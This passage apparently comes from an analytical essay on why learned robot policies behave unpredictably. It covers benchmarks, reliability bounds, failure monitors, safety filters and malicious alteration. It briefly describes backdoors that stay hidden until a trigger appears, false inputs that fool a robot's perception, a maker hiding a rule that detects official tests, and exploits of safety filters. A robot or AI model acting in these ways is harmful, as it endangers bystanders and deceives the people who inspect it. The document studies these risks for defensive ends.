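The ten models in *LIBERO-Plus* show similar unevenness. Changing the camera's viewpoint lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1 to 59.7 per cent, and UniVLA's from 95.2 to 4.3. A different starting posture lowered π0's from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent. New background textures lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by less than five percentage points. The two benchmarks share the underlying tasks and some of the models, so they don't confirm each other independently, but together they make it unlikely that the unevenness comes from one team's choice of disturbances.

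Fei and colleagues also tested changes in pairs. Let s be a model's normal success rate, s_A and s_B its success under change A or change B alone, and s_AB its success under both. If each change removed its own share of successes regardless of the other, we would have

s_AB / s = (s_A / s) × (s_B / s)

If two changes affect a model independently, and it keeps 80 per cent of its success under one and 70 per cent under the other, it would keep 56 per cent under both. Fei and colleagues used a covariance that is negative exactly when the combined result is below this product. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each change and each pair of changes, and the covariance was consistently negative. Testing disturbances one at a time, as Chen and colleagues did, may therefore make a robot look safer than it would be in a kitchen that is both dim and cluttered.

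Simulation has further limits. It represents friction, contact and soft materials only approximately, and the simulated arm doesn't wear out. Both benchmarks score a run only as a success or a failure, so a robot that stops short of the bowl gets the same mark as one that throws it. Designers therefore learn very little from the score about how dangerous the failures are. A simulation can reveal unforeseen responses, but only to the changes that somebody thought to program.

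### Moving a real camera

Trials with real arms confirm that the camera problem also occurs outside simulation. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) reports 360 runs in which an arm put a battery in a box, closed a laptop or took headphones off a stand. The researchers trained π0.5 on recordings from three cameras, then ran it with one camera at a time. With ordinary training, the arm succeeded in 80 of 90 runs from the three familiar camera positions and in 48 of 90 from three new ones. Success with the headphones fell the most, from 25 of 30 runs to 5 of 30, while the arm still closed the laptop in 26 of 30 runs from the new positions.

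Li and colleagues tested two models on five household tasks, with 300 runs for each version of a model at each camera angle. Moving the camera by 5, 10 and 15 degrees lowered π0's success rate from 63.3 per cent to 53.3, 39.3 and 16.0 per cent. GR00T-N1.7's fell from 64.7 to 14.7 per cent over the same range. The training recordings came from five viewpoints, so moderate variety in camera position did not prevent the drop.

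Both teams left out the camera on the robot's wrist, because its view does not change when someone moves the external camera. Leaving it out makes the cause of the failures clearer but probably exaggerates the failures for robots that have both cameras. In *LIBERO-Plus*, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of runs after the experimenters blacked out the external view. But a wrist camera can also move, and Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) observed in *AnyCamVLA* that a shift of 3 centimetres can halve the success rate.

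### What newer methods recover

More varied training can help, though more with some changes than others. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful simulated runs under varied conditions, and its overall success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Most of the gain came in tests with changed cameras, while success from unfamiliar starting postures rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

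Huang and colleagues changed what the training penalises. They used pairs of images that showed the same moment from two cameras, so the right movement was the same for both. If v_A and v_B are the model's outputs for the two views and u is the output that the recorded movement calls for, the penalty is essentially

½(‖v_A − u‖² + ‖v_B − u‖²) + λ‖v_A − v_B‖²

Ordinary training uses only the first part, which measures how far each output is from the recording. The second part penalises disagreement between the views, and λ sets its weight. With the new penalty, the real arm succeeded in 67 of 90 runs from new camera positions, up from 48, and did about as well as before from familiar ones. In a simulated test, the team compared images of different moments instead, and success under changed cameras fell from 87.2 to 25.8 per cent, which is good evidence that matching images by moment matters.

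Li and colleagues had their model estimate the camera's position from the image and plan its movements from the camera's point of view. Heo and colleagues kept the model unchanged and used a second program to compute the image the original camera would have captured.

| Test | Familiar camera, ordinary method (%) | Moved camera, ordinary method (%) | Moved camera, newer method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
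| Fei and colleagues, simulation | 97.6 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Heo and colleagues, simulation, long tasks, largest shift | 92.4 | 14.6 | 86.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm | 88.9 | 53.3 | 74.4 |
| Li and colleagues, real arm, π0 at 15 degrees | 63.3 | 16.0 | 29.3 |
| Li and colleagues, real arm, GR00T-N1.7 at 15 degrees | 64.7 | 14.7 | 33.0 |

The recovery is nearly complete in these simulations and only partial on these real arms, although the tests differ too much for a strict comparison. Heo and colleagues also report almost full recovery on a real arm, but they ran each of four tasks only ten times, and their method requires the camera's exact position. Li and colleagues' method also raised success when the camera had not moved, from 63.3 to 79.0 per cent for π0, so part of its gain does not come from coping better with a moved camera.

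These methods also do not make the remaining failures easy to foresee. In simulation, Huang and colleagues trained a model on a limited range of camera positions. Their new penalty improved performance at unfamiliar distances and sideways angles, but when the camera was higher than any in the training pairs, the model did worse than with ordinary training. A designer who had seen only the other results would probably have predicted an improvement there too.

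### Small errors that grow

A robot's own movements can also take it into unfamiliar conditions. If it reaches a centimetre too far to the left, its next camera image shows its hand where the recorded person's hand never was. Its next movement may then be a little worse, and the errors can grow until it knocks the cup over. A program that labels photographs does not have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph does not change the next. The guarantee from PAC learning assumes unchanged conditions, so it does not cover the robot's case.

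A simple worst case shows how fast the damage can grow. Suppose that at each step the robot has a probability ε of leaving the range of situations in its recordings, and that it never finds its way back. The probability that it has left by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is at most εt. Adding this up over T steps, the expected number of steps outside the range is at most

εT(T + 1)/2

The average number of steps the robot spends outside the range grows roughly with the square of the length of the task. With a chance of error of ε = 0.001 at each step and 220 steps, the limit for a run in *LIBERO-MOR*, the robot leaves the range in about one run in five and spends about 23 steps outside it on average. Doubling the length of the task raises this average to about 84 steps. If the robot recovered immediately after every error, the average for 220 steps would be 0.22.

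Real robots often recover from errors, so this is an upper limit. How well they recover depends largely on whether their training recordings include recoveries. Skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their recordings contain few recoveries for a robot to learn from. *LIBERO-Plus* found steep drops in performance when the arm started in an unfamiliar posture, which puts it off its usual path from the beginning. This suggests that many models recover poorly.

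Late commands cause similar trouble. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the models kept on average 70 per cent of their normal success when some commands were lost at random, but only 48 per cent when commands arrived up to five steps late. This is probably because an arm that misses a command mostly stays where it was and can try again, whereas a late command corrects an error that may no longer exist.

### Learning and updates after sale

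An update meant to improve a robot can change its behaviour in ways its designers did not predict. For example, a company might find that its household robots fail when owners mount the camera too high, so it trains the model on higher viewpoints and sends out an update. Robots whose cameras were already mounted correctly may then become worse at loading the dishwasher.

Heo and colleagues observed this kind of loss in simulation. They trained π0.5 further on images from many viewpoints and tested it on LIBERO's long tasks. With the largest camera shifts, success rose from 14.6 to 71.6 per cent, but with the smallest it fell from 85.6 to 76.4 per cent. Success from the original viewpoint declined steadily during this training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When the extra training covered only one task, performance from new viewpoints got worse on the other nine. These were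 laboratory models, not robots in people's homes, but the update in the example would use the same kind of training.

An update also undermines earlier tests. The 691 flawless trials that would support an error rate below 1 per cent apply only to one fixed policy, so after an update the designers, strictly speaking, have to start again. If each robot keeps learning in its own home, there is soon no single policy to test. A robot whose owner often corrects it for being slow may learn to move faster near the owner's children, while the copy in the laboratory still moves gently.

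### Robots and people reacting to one another

Two robots can block each other even if each does what its designers expect. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a hospital corridor, and each has the rule "move towards the wall with more free space". Both detect more space along the north wall and move there. Now the south wall is free, so both move south. Each robot would pass a stationary trolley, so a designer who tested one robot at a time would never see the problem.

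In this case, some randomness helps. If each robot picks a wall at random at every attempt, they choose the same wall half the time, so the chance that they are still blocking each other after five attempts is 1 in 32. The designers can then predict that the corridor will soon be clear, even though nobody can predict which way each robot will go.

People also adapt to robots. Nurses who notice that the robots always stop for them may start walking straight in front of them. The robots then spend much of the day standing still, and the recordings of cautious nurses that the designers relied on are out of date. Spazian and colleagues' warning about feedback loops between systems applies here too. The camera trials and benchmarks above cannot measure this, because each involves a single robot arm and no people who react to it.

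### Is autonomy the cause?

A learned program can behave in ways its designers didn't foresee even when it has no autonomy. Imagine one that takes in camera images of the kitchen and shows a suggested grip on a screen, while a person steers the arm. If it has learned to reach to the left of the basket, it will suggest gripping thin air after somebody moves the soup. Its designers would be no more likely to foresee this than if the robot were autonomous, but the person steering the arm can see the mistake and ignore the suggestion.

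Autonomy can produce unforeseen behaviour even in a robot that does not learn. A floor cleaner with entirely hand-written rules, driving itself around a house, might run over dog faeces on the carpet, carry on cleaning as its rules require, and spread the mess through three rooms. Its designers knew every rule but had not anticipated this situation, which would not have arisen in an empty test room.

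An open environment, whose contents the designers do not control, is thus enough to make even a simple autonomous robot behave unexpectedly. The bracket-sorting arm, by contrast, is autonomous and uses a learned policy, but its closed cell keeps it predictable until a replacement lamp changes the lighting.

A robot that learns follows rules that nobody has read, and in an open environment it meets situations that nobody has listed. Autonomy lets it act on its choices before anyone checks them, and its errors affect later choices before anyone can correct them. Autonomy therefore causes unforeseen behaviour roughly as removing a guard rail causes falls. It is not a minor cause, because the mistakes of a system that only advises are harmless only if a person stops them from reaching the motors. That person needs time to judge each suggestion and the confidence to reject it. If people accept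 whatever appears on the screen, the system is autonomous in practice.

The experiments support only part of this analysis. Chen and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied the conditions, so their results mostly concern the environment. Huang and colleagues kept the arm, tasks and cameras the same and varied the training. When they tested from new camera positions, the training made a difference of 19 successes in 90. The model drove the arm in all these experiments, so none measured how much autonomy contributed. Measuring that would require running the same model through the same disturbed scenes twice, once by itself and once with a person approving each movement.

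A supervisor would probably catch the arm reaching for the soup instead of the sauce. They might do little to prevent the headphone failures, which Huang and colleagues traced to small alignment errors that are hard to see from the new camera positions. Checking would also be hard work. The arm used by Li and colleagues carried out two seconds of movement at a time, so its supervisor would have to make thirty decisions a minute.

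## Limiting behaviour that cannot be predicted

A supervisor who has to approve thirty movements a minute will probably soon approve everything. Designers may do better to limit what the robot can do, which doesn't require predicting what it will do. Nobody can predict where a goat on a rope will graze, but its owner can be confident that it won't eat vegetables beyond the rope's reach. Agia (2026) takes a related approach in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, trying to make learned policies more reliable through mechanisms that operate around them, such as monitors that detect impending failures.

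This view is largely right, but relying on a bound still requires predictions. The rope protects the vegetables only as long as it holds and nobody moves the stake, and the goat's owner has to predict both. The advantage of using a rope is that these predictions are much easier to check than the goat's intentions.

Bounds also differ in what they limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots with learned control, distinguishes a limit on the expected harm over a whole task from a limit that holds at every step. A robot that bumps into someone once in a thousand errands may satisfy the first limit and still break that person's toe. A bound restricts only the quantity it applies to, so a robot that never moves faster than walking pace can still mix two cleaning agents that give off poisonous gas.

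### Counting clean runs

The simplest way to get a bound is to test the robot many times. If it fails with probability p in each run, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Designers can then ask how large p could be before such a clean record became too lucky to believe. By convention, "too lucky" usually means a probability below 5 per cent, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

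The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/300, so the runs support only the claim that the robot fails less than 1 per cent of the time. The earlier calculation required 691 flawless trials for the same failure rate because it allowed only a one-in-a-thousand risk of being misled by luck.

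A claim of less than one failure in a million runs needs about three million clean runs. *Physical AI* describes an automated test station on which a robot arm performed about 850 runs a day with a drawer, and needed human help only three times in 24 hours. At that rate the tests would take the following time:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 850 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
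| 20 | 13.9% | 34 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.4 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 8.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.5 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 9.7 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the last row would then need 4.7 million runs. Small trials show very little, even when every run succeeds. For ten successes in ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 72 to 100 per cent for the true success rate.

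The 95 per cent means that a robot with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. A company that tested twenty slightly substandard robots could expect about one of them to pass. The figure does not mean that a robot that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

The rule also works only if the runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that failures can cluster, for instance when a sudden change in driving conditions leads an autonomous vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. Suppose engineers perform 300 runs in 30 sessions of ten, and the runs within a session are so alike that they always have the same result. The engineers effectively have only 30 trials, enough to support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10 per cent.

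*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes acceptance tests for policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. The simulated episodes are kept independent by drawing a new starting state and new random noise for each one, but nobody can reset a real environment, such as a kitchen, as thoroughly.

Clean runs also provide no evidence about conditions they didn't include, and in *LIBERO-MOR* every model lost at least a third of its successes under disturbance. A good way to discover weaknesses is to have a program vary the disturbances in a simulation until the robot fails. But *Physical AI* notes that engineers can calculate a failure rate from such a search only if they know how likely each disturbance is, and the result still depends on the simulator.

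Other evidence, such as experience with similar machines, might help designers reach one in a million. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends using Bayesian methods to combine such evidence with test results. These methods start from a justified degree of confidence and revise it as results come in. The paper also warns that, for extremely high reliability, the other evidence would have to justify very strong confidence before the tests began. A new robot with a new policy will usually lack that evidence.

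### What an update does to the evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that the tests behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies a similar rule to language-model services, where the version includes the model and the provider's standing instructions, filters and request routing. For a household robot, the version would also include the rented planner.

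Suppose a company has sold 1,000 robots and each fetches 100 things a day. Together they complete three million fetches in 30 days, which is about enough evidence for a one-in-a-million claim. If the company updates the policy every month, it will have used its customers as test subjects and will replace the policy at about the time it finishes collecting the evidence.

An update more often weakens the old evidence than invalidates it. If the company changes only the robot's voice, the earlier runs are still good evidence about its grip. But the company also needs an argument that the voice software cannot affect the arm, for instance by using up computing time that the arm's controller needs. If it retrained the policy, it would struggle to make a similar argument.

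### What engineers can prove

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system never violates a stated condition. Unlike tests, which sample the possible cases, a proof covers every case the model allows.

Take a delivery cart that moves at no more than 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Every tenth of a second, it measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. If the distance is less than 0.5 metres, it brakes to a stop and does not move forward again while the obstacle is there.

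To prove that the cart cannot hit a wall, we consider the worst case. One measurement is just above 0.5 metres, so the cart travels another 0.1 metres at full speed before the next one. The braking distance from speed v at a rate a is v²/(2a), which is 0.25 metres here. The cart therefore travels 0.35 metres in total and stops at least 0.15 metres from the wall.

The proof does not depend on why the cart was heading for the wall, so it applies even if a learned policy that nobody understands is choosing the route. It holds only if the sensor detects the obstacle, and a sensor might miss a glass door. The brakes must also work as well on a wet floor as on a dry one, and the obstacle must stay still, so the proof does not cover a child running towards the cart.

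Engineers can prove similar guarantees for machines that are harder to stop. *Physical AI* describes work by Bak and colleagues on a model of an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. The motor has limited strength, so the pole can lean too far to recover. They calculated a region of recoverable states in advance, then used further calculations during operation to determine when a simple backup controller had to take over from a more advanced one. The advanced controller can behave strangely without letting the pole fall, as long as the switch happens in time. The guarantee applies only to that model, so engineers would have to repeat the work for another machine.

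The calculations soon become impossible for more complicated bodies. One standard method is to divide the range of each variable into steps and work out, for every combination, whether the machine can still avoid trouble. With 100 steps each for angle and speed, a pendulum has 10,000 combinations. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, which gives 10^24 combinations. Engineers can use approximations, but *Physical AI* cautions that these may weaken the guarantee.

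A large learned policy is even harder to verify, because its input includes camera images containing many thousands of numbers. GS and colleagues say that proving a neural policy has no errors is computationally intractable when the tester can only query it. A tester with access to the parameters can attempt more, but would also have to specify exactly what to prove. That is difficult for a rule such as "the arm never touches a hand", because the policy receives pixels and nobody has a formula that identifies exactly which images contain a hand.

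Engineers can prove that a robot arm avoids every place where its vision system detects a hand, but the arm may still hit a hand that the system missed. In an open environment, the model used in the proof would also need to include dogs, ladders and everything else that might turn up. A designer who could list all of these would already face much less unforeseen behaviour.

### Restricting the conditions

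Designers can make testing and proof easier by restricting where and when the robot works. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system is designed to work in. For the bracket-sorting arm, this is one closed cell with its particular lamps. The restriction removes many of the situations in which the policy might behave unexpectedly, though it does not improve the policy itself.

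GS and colleagues map such a domain by experiment. They run a policy in simulation with different amounts of noise in its sensor readings and movements, and accept a combination of noise levels only if the upper bound on the policy's failure rate stays within a chosen limit. With a limit of 5 per cent and 90 per cent confidence, a combination passes after 45 episodes without a failure. But if 100 combinations all had a true failure rate just above 5 per cent, about ten would pass by luck. A map of many combinations therefore needs a stricter test for each one than a single combination tested alone would.

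The robot also needs something to keep it inside its domain. The walls of a factory cell do this without any software. A household robot that works well only in good light needs a light sensor and a rule that stops it at dusk, and its designers can add these only if they know light matters. To handle conditions that nobody thought to measure, the robot would need a more general way to detect that it is about to fail.

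### Predicting failure during a run

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a program designed to predict a robot's failures while it is operating. It combines two warning signs, unfamiliar camera images and high uncertainty over the robot's next action.

FIPER detects unfamiliar images by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change. The developers train the second to reproduce the first one's outputs on images from successful runs, so the two agree closely on familiar images and tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones. FIPER detects indecision by having the policy generate many possible next movements from the same images and measuring how scattered they are. An arm may reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, so the measure stays low when the movements form a few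 tight groups. FIPER raises an alarm only when both the disagreement and the scatter, each added up over a short period, exceed their thresholds.

The researchers set the thresholds using successful runs alone, 50 for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real ones. In the real tasks, robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair into position. The tests included deliberate changes, such as blocks of a different size. Averaged over the five tasks, the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the signs and set the thresholds:

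| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signs, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either sign, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last rule catches every failure because it interrupts almost every run. Even the first rule would be tiresome in a robot that seldom fails. If 50 of 1,000 runs were going to fail, FIPER would catch about 45 of them and interrupt about 330 of the 950 that were going well, so nearly nine alarms in ten would be false. The robot's owner might well start ignoring the alarms. A robot in familiar surroundings should cause fewer false alarms than these tests did. But Römer and colleagues chose the type of threshold by its performance on the same five tasks, so the rates may be somewhat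 better than they would be on new tasks.

FIPER has a mathematical guarantee that, for some types of threshold, the probability of a false alarm in a new successful run stays below a chosen level, provided that conditions match those of the calibration runs. The guarantee does not cover the sensitive threshold that caught 91 per cent of failures. It also puts no limit on missed failures under any threshold, because that would require examples of failures, which the researchers deliberately did not use. The evidence that FIPER detects failures, which is what would protect a bystander, therefore comes only from the experiments.

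### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

A correct alarm can still come too late for the robot to recover. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot at many points during each run, then restarted it from those points to see which responses could still succeed. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of 66 failed runs by OpenVLA-OFT under changed conditions contained a point from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the arm could also perform a scripted recovery, in which it paused, sometimes let go of the object and drew back. In the other 32 runs, by the same estimate, neither response had an even chance at any of the points tested.

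They also calculated when it pays to stop a run and start again. If a share p of runs fail and the monitor catches a share d of those failures, acting on its alarms pays as long as the false-alarm rate f satisfies

f < (p / (1 − p)) × d × (S / C)

S is the average saving from stopping a failing run early, and C is the average loss from interrupting a good one. In the simulations, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs before the losses outweighed the savings.

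The limit on false alarms depends on how much harm a failure would do, and it seems to count heavily against FIPER only when that harm is small. All the failed runs in *RESCUE* ran out of time, so stopping them early saved only time. Suppose 5 per cent of runs fail and the monitor catches 91 per cent of the failures. If S equals C, the limit on false alarms is 4.8 per cent. If stopping a failing run prevents ten times as much loss as a false alarm causes, perhaps because the robot would otherwise break a window, the limit is 48 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 35 per cent is acceptable. When the likely failure is a crushed hand, almost any number of false alarms is acceptable, as long as stopping protects the hand.

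### A speed limit that depends on distance

A safety filter does not have to predict whether a run will fail, because it checks every command before the motors carry it out. A simple filter for keeping a robot away from people uses the rule

v ≤ λ(d − d_min)

where v is the speed at which the gap between robot and person is closing, d is the distance between them, and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. The setting λ determines how cautiously the robot approaches. With d_min = 0.5 metres and λ = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1.0 metre per second when it is 1.5 metres away, but only at 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.6 metres away. At 0.5 metres it may not approach at all.

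The rule is a simple case of what engineers call a control barrier function. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the general condition, which limits how quickly a measure of safety may fall and makes the limit tighter as the measure gets closer to zero. Here the measure is h = d − d_min, and it may fall no faster than λh. If a robot starts with a margin h₀ and always approaches as fast as the rule allows, its margin after t seconds is

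h = h₀ × e^(−λt)

The distance approaches zero but never reaches it. Starting from 1.5 metres, the robot would be 0.87 metres away after one second and 0.55 metres away after three.

The filter selects the permitted command closest to the policy's command. If the policy's command is 0.8 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter changes nothing, but at 1 metre it cuts the speed to 0.5 metres per second. Nobody has to predict the policy's next command. Of all the methods here, this one is most like the goat's rope, and like the rope it depends on a few assumptions.

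The measured distances have to be correct. Suppose the sensor overestimates every distance by 0.2 metres. When the person is 0.6 metres away, the filter uses 0.8 metres and allows 0.3 metres per second, three times the proper limit. The robot can then come within 0.3 metres of the person while the measured distance is still 0.5 metres. If the camera misses the person altogether, the filter may use the distance to the wall behind them. The policy often relies on the same camera, so a dirty lens can cause errors in both the policy and the filter that should catch the policy's mistakes.

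The settings have to suit the robot's ability to brake. If a designer raises λ to 5 per second so that the robot can approach faster, the rule allows 5 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres. To keep obeying the rule from there, the robot has to brake at λ²h, or 25 metres per second squared, which is more than two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. Few robots could brake that hard without falling over or skidding, so for most robots the formula's apparent guarantee would not hold.

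A safe action also has to be available. If a person 0.6 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second, and the safety condition allows the gap to close at no more than 0.1 metres per second, the robot has to back away at 1.1 metres per second, which it cannot do with a wall behind it. Under the definition in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025), a function is a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one command that satisfies the condition. This is fairly easy to check for a cart in an empty hall but may be impossible for a humanoid between a table and two children, in which case the designers have to decide in advance what the robot does when the filter finds no such command.

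*When are safety filters safe?* (2025) shows that a filter can enforce its limit perfectly and still cause another part of the system's state to grow without bound. Something similar could happen if a robot had to take a quick step to stay upright and the filter forbade the step because somebody was standing there. The filter would keep the robot's foot away from that person, but the robot might fall on them.

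Such limits can matter even when nothing in the robot is broken. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a malicious user could exploit a humanoid robot's safety filters.

### Why switching off can be dangerous

People use the emergency stop when every other protection fails. *Physical AI* summarises the three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power. Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, although the standard allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard.

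Cutting the power is usually a good way to stop a floor cleaner, because it rolls to a halt. A standing humanoid, however, constantly uses its motors to keep its knees from folding and to correct its balance. Without power it falls, and nobody controls the direction. It is most likely to land on the person it was already too close to. If the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram humanoid drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 172 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 3.5 metres.

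A robot that freezes its joints in the middle of a stride can still topple over. A controlled stop is better if the robot can kneel or sit down before it loses power. But kneeling takes time and requires working sensors, motors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be why somebody pressed the stop button. If the robot keeps its power to stay upright, its arms may also keep moving.

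Designers need several fallback responses in a fixed order, each relying on fewer working parts than the one before. A humanoid might first try to stand still, then kneel, and cut its power only if it could do neither. Designers can also keep people further away than the robot's height, so that it has room to fall.

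## Malicious alteration, and its use for fraud or harm

A delivery cart that brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 0.5 metres ahead is safe only while that number stays the same. If somebody changes it to 0.05, the proof that the cart stops in time no longer applies, because it was based on the original distance. Designers of tests, filters and alarms mostly assume that nobody will try to defeat them. An attacker can look for the one situation in a thousand that the designers missed and then bring it about.

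Malicious alteration is a deliberate change to a robot's behaviour, against the interests of the people it serves or works near. This excludes accidents, including some that Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, classes as unintentional attacks. In one of his invented examples, a woman in Kansas asks her autonomous car to take her father to Manhattan, a town in the same state, and several hours later it delivers him to New York. Nobody in the example wanted him to end up there, so this is unforeseen behaviour. Colledanchise expects accidents to outnumber attacks because robots will have more inexperienced users than attackers, which is plausible.

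### Five ways to change what a robot does

In a takeover, someone commands the robot without permission, and may do so without changing its software. For example, a stranger who gets into the owner's account can steer a household robot with the same remote-control feature the owner uses.

An attacker can also change the software or a setting and then leave. The robot still selects its own actions, but by different rules. A backdoor is especially hard to notice because the robot behaves normally until the attacker's chosen signal appears.

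An attacker can mislead a robot with false inputs, without changing its commands or software. Colledanchise put up a printed picture of a fire extinguisher, and a commercial image-recognition service labelled it a fire extinguisher with a score of 94 per cent. An arsonist could therefore replace real extinguishers with pictures before a security robot made its rounds. *Clustering and Analysis of Vulnerabilities Present in Different Robot Types* (2020) cites a similar case involving a much larger machine, in which a University of Texas research group fed false navigation signals to an 80-million-dollar yacht at sea.

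A permitted user can misuse a robot without hacking it. For example, a man might use his own robot to frighten his neighbour while the robot works normally. Calling this "alteration" stretches the word, because the software doesn't change. But he has deliberately made the robot act against the interests of someone near it, and owning the robot doesn't make the harm to his neighbour any smaller.

Finally, a maker can build a hidden purpose into a robot before selling it. The buyer never sees a change, because there was never a version without that purpose to compare it with.

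One act can belong to more than one of these kinds. In another of Colledanchise's invented cases, a nurse teaches a care robot to lift patients by demonstrating the movement, and deliberately demonstrates one that hurts them. This changes the robot's learned policy, but a check for intruders would not detect it because she is a permitted user.

### A speed limit and a hidden data stream

The owner of a household robot might remove its speed limit because it takes too long to clear the table. If she lives alone and has no visitors while it is running, she risks only herself, and it would be odd to call the change malicious. A warehouse manager who makes the same change, knowing that the robots will now pass workers too fast to stop, does meet the definition. He doesn't want anyone to get hurt, but he is willing to put other people at risk to get more parcels out by evening.

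If the manager honestly but wrongly believed that the faster robots could still stop in time, he was careless but not malicious. The definition therefore works best if it requires the person to know that the change is against other people's interests, or not to care whether it is. It should not require a wish to do harm, since a thief who disables a security robot may not want to hurt anyone.

Concealed data collection is harder to classify. According to ZME Science's *Cybersecurity Experts Say These Humanoid Robots Secretly Send Data to China*, security researchers Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sends data to servers in China every few minutes without telling its owner. The data includes battery levels and joint measurements, which a maker might reasonably want for maintenance. The article says it also includes sound and pictures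 from the robot's microphones and cameras.

Nobody changed these robots after they left the factory, so we have to compare their behaviour with what the maker led buyers to expect. On that reading, secretly streaming pictures of someone's living room is malicious alteration if the maker did it on purpose. It would not count if the maker had clearly announced the stream, however much a buyer disliked it, or if an engineer had forgotten to switch off a diagnostic feature. ZME Science reports that the study points to deliberate design, but the passage it quotes argues only that someone could use the channels for surveillance. The G1 is therefore only a possible case of malicious alteration.

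### Who would do it, and with what access

What an attacker can do depends largely on how close he is to the robot. The examples below are invented, except the one for a state, which is a real claim.

| Actor | Usual access | Likely motive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | A network connection, or the robot itself in the street | Money, goods or private information | Moves boxes in front of a delivery robot until it turns into an alley |
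| Competitor | A supplier, a bribed worker or the network | Damage to a rival's products or name | Shifts the welds on a rival's production line |
| Insider | A valid password and time alone with the robot | A grudge, money or cruelty | Teaches a care robot a painful way of lifting |
| Owner | Nearly everything, once the robot is paid for | Speed, amusement or harassment | Removes a speed limit in a busy warehouse |
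| Maker | The design, and often every later update | Sales, data or a passed inspection | Hides a rule that detects an official test |
| State | Suppliers, networks and radio signals | Spying or war | Claims to have hijacked a foreign drone |

Colledanchise's alley example shows that a thief may need very little access to a robot. The criminals never touch its software. They keep moving cardboard boxes, and the robot keeps choosing sensible detours, each of which takes it closer to the alley. A robot that could not choose its own route would have stopped at the first box.

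A maker can alter far more robots than a thief can, because a single update can change every robot of a model overnight. An outsider who gained control of the update system could do the same, so the number of robots sold matters as much as what each one can do.

The entry for a state is based on thin evidence. *Clustering and Analysis of Vulnerabilities Present in Different Robot Types* lists a 2011 newspaper article in which an Iranian engineer says that Iran hijacked a US drone. Iran had an obvious interest in people believing him.

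Some attackers have no technical access to the robot and don't seem to want it. Colledanchise lists several assaults on robots, including the 2015 destruction of hitchBOT, which had hitchhiked across Canada, Germany and the Netherlands before someone in Philadelphia beheaded it. A man in Moscow attacked another robot with a baseball bat while it pleaded for help. These violent attacks disabled the robots but did not turn them against anyone.

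### The shell game

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed how small a malicious change can be. They begin with an imaginary game against a swindler who hides a ball under one of two cups. Your robot assistant, Walter, uses X-ray vision to find the ball, points to the right cup, and stops you whenever you are about to choose the wrong one. To do this, Walter has to predict how you will respond to its pointing and represent, in some form, that you would rather not lose your money.

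The researchers built a version with two Nao robots, which are humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One played the assistant and the other the human. Two marked spots on the floor of a 3 by 2.5 metre arena replaced the cups. The assistant had information on which spot was right, and the robot playing the human began each trial by walking towards one of them. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots, and a desktop computer controlled them over Wi-Fi.

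About once a second, the assistant's program first listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right spot, or point to the left or right spot. It then predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It worked out which spot the "human" was heading for from the direction of walking, and assumed that the "human" would change course if the assistant pointed elsewhere. It also assumed that the robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. Finally, it scored each predicted outcome.

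The score for either robot depends on d, its final distance in metres from the wrong spot:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

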